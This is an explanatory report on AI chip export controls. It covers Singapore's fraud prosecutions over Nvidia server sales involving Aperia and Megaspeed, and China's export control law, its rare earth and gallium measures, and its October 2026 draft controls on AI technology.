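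Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). That would buy about 1,390 servers at $281,000 each, or 11,100 chips if each server held eight. The true number depends on the server models and could be quite different.

By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. Three of the companies belong to Aperia, a Singaporean technology group.

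| Person | Position | Alleged offences |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | Fraud and money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud and fraudulent trading |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial | Acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct |

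Prosecutors accuse the three Aperia executives of telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Li allegedly told Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million. Wei allegedly used more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds to buy a house (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*).

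Prosecutors charged Shi on 13 November 2026 over 917 servers that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly bought from Aperia International in 41 transactions. These sales could also strengthen the fraud case, because if Aperia planned from the start to resell the servers, it lied when it named itself as the end user, regardless of where the servers ended up.

The other four defendants had not yet entered pleas at the start of July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. Since police were still adding defendants in November, a full trial may not begin soon.

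### Fraud instead of illegal export

When police announced the first charges, they said Customs was also looking for offences under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. They did not mention the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, although it is the law written for sensitive exports.

Several features of the Act could explain why prosecutors charged fraud instead. To show that the servers were listed goods, they would have to prove what was inside them and compare it with the list in force on the day of each export. Even if the servers were listed, the exporters may have had permits for Malaysia, and lying to get a permit carries at most a year in prison and a fine of S$50,000. If the servers were not listed, the Act's catch-all provision would help prosecutors only if they had evidence of a link to weapons of mass destruction. Fraud by false representation, under section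 424B of the Penal Code, carries up to 20 years in prison, ten times the maximum for a first offence under the Act.

The court could convict the defendants of fraud for lying without deciding whether AI servers are strategic goods or whether anyone may send them to China. A future trader who disclosed the real buyer to a careless supplier would not be committing this kind of fraud.

Fraud charges also depend on the supplier having been deceived. Shanmugam described fraud as making false statements to induce someone to do something they otherwise would not do. If a supplier's own manager knew where the servers were going, as American prosecutors allege of a Supermicro co-founder in a separate case, a defendant could argue that nobody was deceived. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore's laws were adequate and the issue was enforcement, though he did not rule out changing them. He is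 probably right about buyers who lie, but the law is weaker against an open sale of chips that are not on the control list.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company registered in Singapore. It rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in South-East Asia, according to the Associated Press. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products, enough for some 57,000 chips at $35,000 each. According to the Malaysian trade ministry, Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports servers and chips for data centres that it rents in Malaysia (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

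The dispute is over whether all the hardware stayed there. American authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Officials will probably refuse any licence to supply it. The company says its business is legitimate and that it complies with American export controls.

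Singaporean police are investigating whether anyone made false declarations in Singapore about where the servers were going. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. In February 2026, police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. They did give her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information about her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

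The legal position depends on what happened to the servers and who owns the company. The table covers sales before the American rule of November 2026.

| What happened | American law | Singaporean law |
|---|---|---|
| The servers stayed in Malaysia, and the operator was not Chinese-owned | Renting them to Chinese customers was generally not treated as an export | No offence in the rental itself |
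| The servers stayed in Malaysia, but the operator's ultimate parent was based in China | The sale needed a licence from November 2023 | No offence unless someone lied in Singapore or lacked a required permit |
| Someone sent the servers on to China | Illegal without a licence | Probably an offence if someone in Singapore knowingly declared a false destination |

Singaporean police cannot establish the facts from company declarations alone. They also need suppliers' records from the United States and evidence from Malaysia about where the servers went. In March 2025 Shanmugam described good, longstanding cooperation with both countries. By November 2026 his ministry complained that Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent and that repeated requests to American authorities had produced little. Those authorities may have been protecting their own investigations. During Teo's visit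 to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to keep discussing the case (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

Malaysian authorities may find the most important evidence. On 13 November, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

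The Strategic Goods (Control) Act also limits when Singapore's officials can share information they obtain under it to help a foreign prosecution. Unless whoever controls the information consents, the offence must involve strategic goods or something usable for weapons of mass destruction or missiles to deliver them. A powerful server might qualify even if it is not on the strategic goods list, but a defendant could dispute that. Singapore could remove the doubt by adding AI chips to the list, and it would still make its own licensing decisions.

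## China's Export Control Law and its controls on materials and AI technology

China imports far more AI chips than it exports, so its export controls affect AI hardware mainly through the materials that go into chips and chipmaking machines. Its Export Control Law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, created a single national framework for controls that separate ministries had previously run. The Congressional Research Service's *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) dates the law's first draft to June 2017, nearly two years before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List.

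### Definitions, lists and the catch-all

China's Export Control Law defines dual-use items as goods, technologies and services that have civilian uses and also either have military uses or could help increase "military potential" (official English translation in China Justice Observer, *Export Control Law of China (2020)*, 2020). Because it includes services, this definition is broader than that of the American Act, which covers only commodities, software and technology. China could therefore add the rental of computing power to its control list without a new statute.

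A controlled item is exported when it is transferred out of mainland China, including to Hong Kong, or when a Chinese person or company supplies it to a foreigner. For example, a Shanghai company exports a controlled design by showing it to a Canadian visitor.

China's cabinet supplemented the law with detailed regulations that took effect on 1 December 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version in *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2026). China published its first unified control list two weeks before the regulations took effect, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *China’s dual-use export control regulations*. The list has about 700 items and merged the existing lists without changing what they covered, according to China Briefing's *China Issues New Export Control Regulations*.

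With cabinet approval, the commerce ministry can also put temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. It may extend each control twice, for a maximum of six years.

The catch-all requires a licence for any other item if the exporter knows, should know or has been told by officials that the item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or terrorism, or may endanger "national security or interest". The law does not define the national interest. If a Chinese company were selling an unlisted chemical to an American factory that makes AI chips, Chinese officials could require a licence by telling the company that the sale might endanger China's interests. Malaysia's catch-all would cover such a sale only if someone suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction.

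The ministry keeps two lists of foreign buyers. It can put buyers on a watchlist if they fail to cooperate with checks on how they use Chinese goods. Exporters then need a separate licence for each sale to those buyers, and the usual 45-working-day deadline for a decision no longer applies. The stricter control list is for buyers that break the end-use rules, may endanger China's security or interests, or would use the goods for terrorism. Exporters may not sell controlled items to these buyers without special permission.

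The regulations also affect American controls, because Chinese companies must report any foreign government's request for an export control inspection and may not agree to it without the ministry's consent. A company that let an American official check the Nvidia H200s in its Shanghai data centre without that consent could be fined up to 3 million yuan, or about $440,000.

### Fines of up to twenty times the sale

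For larger violations, the law sets minimum and maximum fines as multiples of the "illegal turnover". The table shows these fines for an illegal sale worth $1 million.

| Violation | Multiple of turnover | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting without a licence | 5 to 10 | $5 million to $10 million |
| Selling to a buyer on the control list in breach of the rules | 10 to 20 | $10 million to $20 million |

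The maximum American civil penalty for the same sale would be $2 million. China also confiscates the illegal gains, can refuse the exporter's licence applications for five years, and can prosecute serious cases as crimes. Shipping firms, banks and online marketplaces that knowingly help face fines of three to five times the illegal turnover.

Under China's law, a trader who makes $3 million on an illegal sale of $10 million could be fined up to $100 million. The sale would be profitable on average only if the chance of receiving that maximum fine was below 3%, compared with 15% for the American maximum.

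An exporter refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final, and the exporter cannot challenge it in court.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium. It also refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which make magnets stronger or more resistant to heat. AI hardware depends on both gallium and rare earths, though a server's parts list may not show how.

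| Material | Use | Main Chinese control |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Efficient power supplies; lasers for optical links | Licence for all destinations since August 2023 |
| Germanium | Optical fibre; layers used in making gate-all-around transistors | Licence for all destinations since August 2023 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Magnets for precise motors in chipmaking machines | Licence for all destinations since April 2025 |
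| Yttrium | Coatings that protect the inside of etching machines | Licence for all destinations since April 2025 |
| Erbium | Amplifiers for long optical links between data centres | October 2025 control, suspended |

A chip factory needs only small amounts of most of these materials, so it can afford to stockpile them and pay much higher prices, but it often has no quick substitute. New supplies of gallium are slow to arrive because gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and few plants outside China extract it.

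In December 2024 China went beyond licensing and banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some superhard materials to the United States. It also banned sales of any dual-use item to American military users, and threatened to punish companies in other countries that passed Chinese materials on to American buyers. Some banned material still reached the United States through other countries, by routes similar to those smugglers use for Nvidia chips. In July 2025 Reuters reported unusually large American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico.

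The rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 had a faster effect. They covered exports of seven elements to every destination, and the ministry approved applications slowly. China had not banned magnet exports to Ford, but the delays left the company short of magnets, and by May it had to close a Chicago factory for a week.

### The 0.1% rule of October 2025

On 9 October 2025 the commerce ministry extended its rare earth controls to foreign companies. The 2024 regulations allow it to do this in three situations, all involving transfers between places outside mainland China:

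- The product contains specified Chinese items.
- Someone made it abroad with specified Chinese technology.
- It is itself a specified Chinese item.

The second of these resembles the American foreign direct product rule. Under the ministry's rule on Chinese content, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, such as magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value.

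Suppose a German company sells a one-kilogram magnet to an American maker of chipmaking machines for $200. The threshold is

0.001 × $200 = $0.20.

If the magnet contains 30 grams of Chinese dysprosium, at an assumed price of $300 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth

0.03 × $300 = $9.

That is 4.5% of the price, or 45 times China's 0.1% threshold, so the German company would need permission from Beijing. The comparable American threshold is normally 25%, and the same magnet would be well below it. Almost any magnet with deliberately added Chinese dysprosium would reach the 0.1% threshold.

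The ministry planned to refuse most applications involving military users. It would decide case by case if the item was for developing or making any of the following:

- logic chips at 14 nanometres or below
- memory chips with at least 256 layers
- the machines and materials used to make either kind of chip
- AI with potential military uses

This would have covered the German magnet, because the American company's machines make advanced chips. It would also have covered supplies for the factories that make Nvidia's processors and the memory beside them. The 2024 regulations require licence applicants to submit their contracts, a technical description and documents about the end user. The rule could therefore have given Beijing detailed information about the chip industry's suppliers even if it had approved every application.

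China would have had trouble inspecting the German company's books. But it could have threatened the company's supplies, as the United States could with TSMC. A magnet maker that ignored the rule might have lost access to Chinese dysprosium, and little was available elsewhere.

The provisions on foreign-made products were due to take effect on 1 December 2025. In November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, so no foreign company needed a licence under the 0.1% threshold.

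The year ended without a settlement, and on 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the pause to 10 January 2027 in a statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that both governments were formalising an extension of their trade truce before another expected meeting between the two presidents.

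The ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is on a separate schedule. The ministry suspended it in November 2025 and has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) once describes the pause as lasting "through 2027" but also gives the January date.

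Despite the two suspensions, exporters still need licences for gallium, germanium and the seven rare earths listed in April 2025, and the ban on selling dual-use items to American military users remains in force.

### The October 2026 draft on AI technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The same draft also covers 17 technologies in biotechnology and solar power. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports, according to the commerce and science ministries' notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (MOFCOM, 2026). The Export Control Law's fines and the 2024 rules on foreign-made goods therefore don't appear to apply automatically.

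The draft would ban exports of some technologies and require a licence for others. The ban would cover AI systems that generate and alter malicious software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also cover the core technology of models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of agents that serve national defence. Models trained on the less sensitive category of "important data" would need a licence whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

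The draft also lists design technology for AI chips that sit beside or on top of other chips in one package. The H100 uses this kind of packaging to connect its processor to its memory. But the commerce ministry said the controls do not cover products made with the listed AI technologies. Huawei could therefore sell a finished Ascend chip abroad without a licence under this catalogue, though it might need one to share the design.

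For AI models, whether the controls apply depends on restricted technology moving from China to another country. The table shows how the ministry's explanation applies to a model that would need a licence.

| How a Chinese company supplies the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| As a light version on the user's device | Not a technology export |
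| On its own cloud servers abroad | Export, but can qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Export that generally needs a licence |
| By releasing it as open source for the first time | Export with an automatic licence |

Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad or have their chips made there. These exemptions protect the main ways Chinese AI companies reach foreign users. They also do not restrict remote access, whereas the American rule of November 2026 focuses on it.

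An automatic licence still gives officials some control. A company would have to tell the ministry about a restricted model before releasing its weights, although approval should follow almost immediately. Nobody can take the weights back once they are public, so this notice is the government's last chance to intervene.

Companies already have to register before they export any of the listed technologies, including in deals that had begun but not finished by 16 October. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. The duty covers sales, licences and changes of ownership. If an American company bought a Chinese start-up that held a listed technology, the deal would need registration even if no files left China. By late October DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, had completed registration, according to a social media account affiliated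 with the state broadcaster.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministry cited safety and misuse, warning that AI-generated malicious software could threaten critical infrastructure, and said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with the United States. Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI by July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, so the draft was probably more than a quick response to events that autumn.

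### Non-proliferation or bargaining

Chinese officials present these measures as ordinary export controls. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China's new regulations on export control of dual-use items* (2024) said the 2024 regulations followed international norms and supported non-proliferation. The commerce ministry said of the AI draft that such revisions had been routine since 2001 and did not target any particular country, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

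Foreign critics see the controls as a way to pressure other governments. Article 48 of the law gives this view some support, because it lets China take reciprocal measures against any country that abuses export controls and endangers China's security or interests.

| Chinese measure | What had just happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: gallium and germanium licences | The Netherlands and Japan had adopted controls on chipmaking machines | In force |
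| 3 December 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | The day before, Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and listed about 140 companies, most of them Chinese | Suspended to 27 January |
| 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier | In force |
| 9 October 2025: wider rare earth controls and the 0.1% rule | Ten days earlier, Washington had extended its Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries | Suspended to 10 January |

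Four close matches are hard to explain as routine administration. The suspensions are even stronger evidence, because the American rule on subsidiaries and the Chinese rare earth measures are both suspended until 10 January 2027. If China needed the 0.1% rule to keep its materials out of weapons, that need would not go away for exactly as long as Washington suspended an unrelated rule on company ownership.

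China treated its list of foreign buyers the same way. It added 28 American companies in April 2025, during the tariff dispute, and suspended those listings the following month as part of a truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy linked to the commerce ministry, described the latest gallium and germanium suspension as a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", language more typical of a concession in trade talks than of a control on weapons materials.

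The Chinese account fits other parts of the system better. The basic licence requirements for gallium, germanium and seven rare earths apply to every country and have survived the truce, as has the ban on sales to the American military. Dysprosium magnets go into missiles, and a government that expects to face those missiles has a security reason to restrict the magnets. But the licence requirements are also useful in negotiations, because officials can speed up or slow down approvals without changing any rule.

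The United States has also bargained with its export controls. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip design software to China, and in July it lifted the restriction under a deal that included faster Chinese approvals for rare earth exports. Both governments had followed their security laws when they imposed their restrictions, and each then gave up a restriction to get something from the other.

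The AI draft fits the pattern less neatly. It came a few weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, when the two governments agreed to reduce some tariffs and start talks on AI, rather than days after a new American restriction. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, nevertheless said the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026). The exemptions for open source and online services suggest that China mainly wants to keep certain know-how at home while its companies expand abroad.

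China has used the same catalogue of technologies for leverage before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content recommendation technology to the catalogue. A sale that included TikTok's algorithm then needed Beijing's permission. If China adopts the AI draft, it could gain a similar veto over foreign takeovers of Chinese AI companies.
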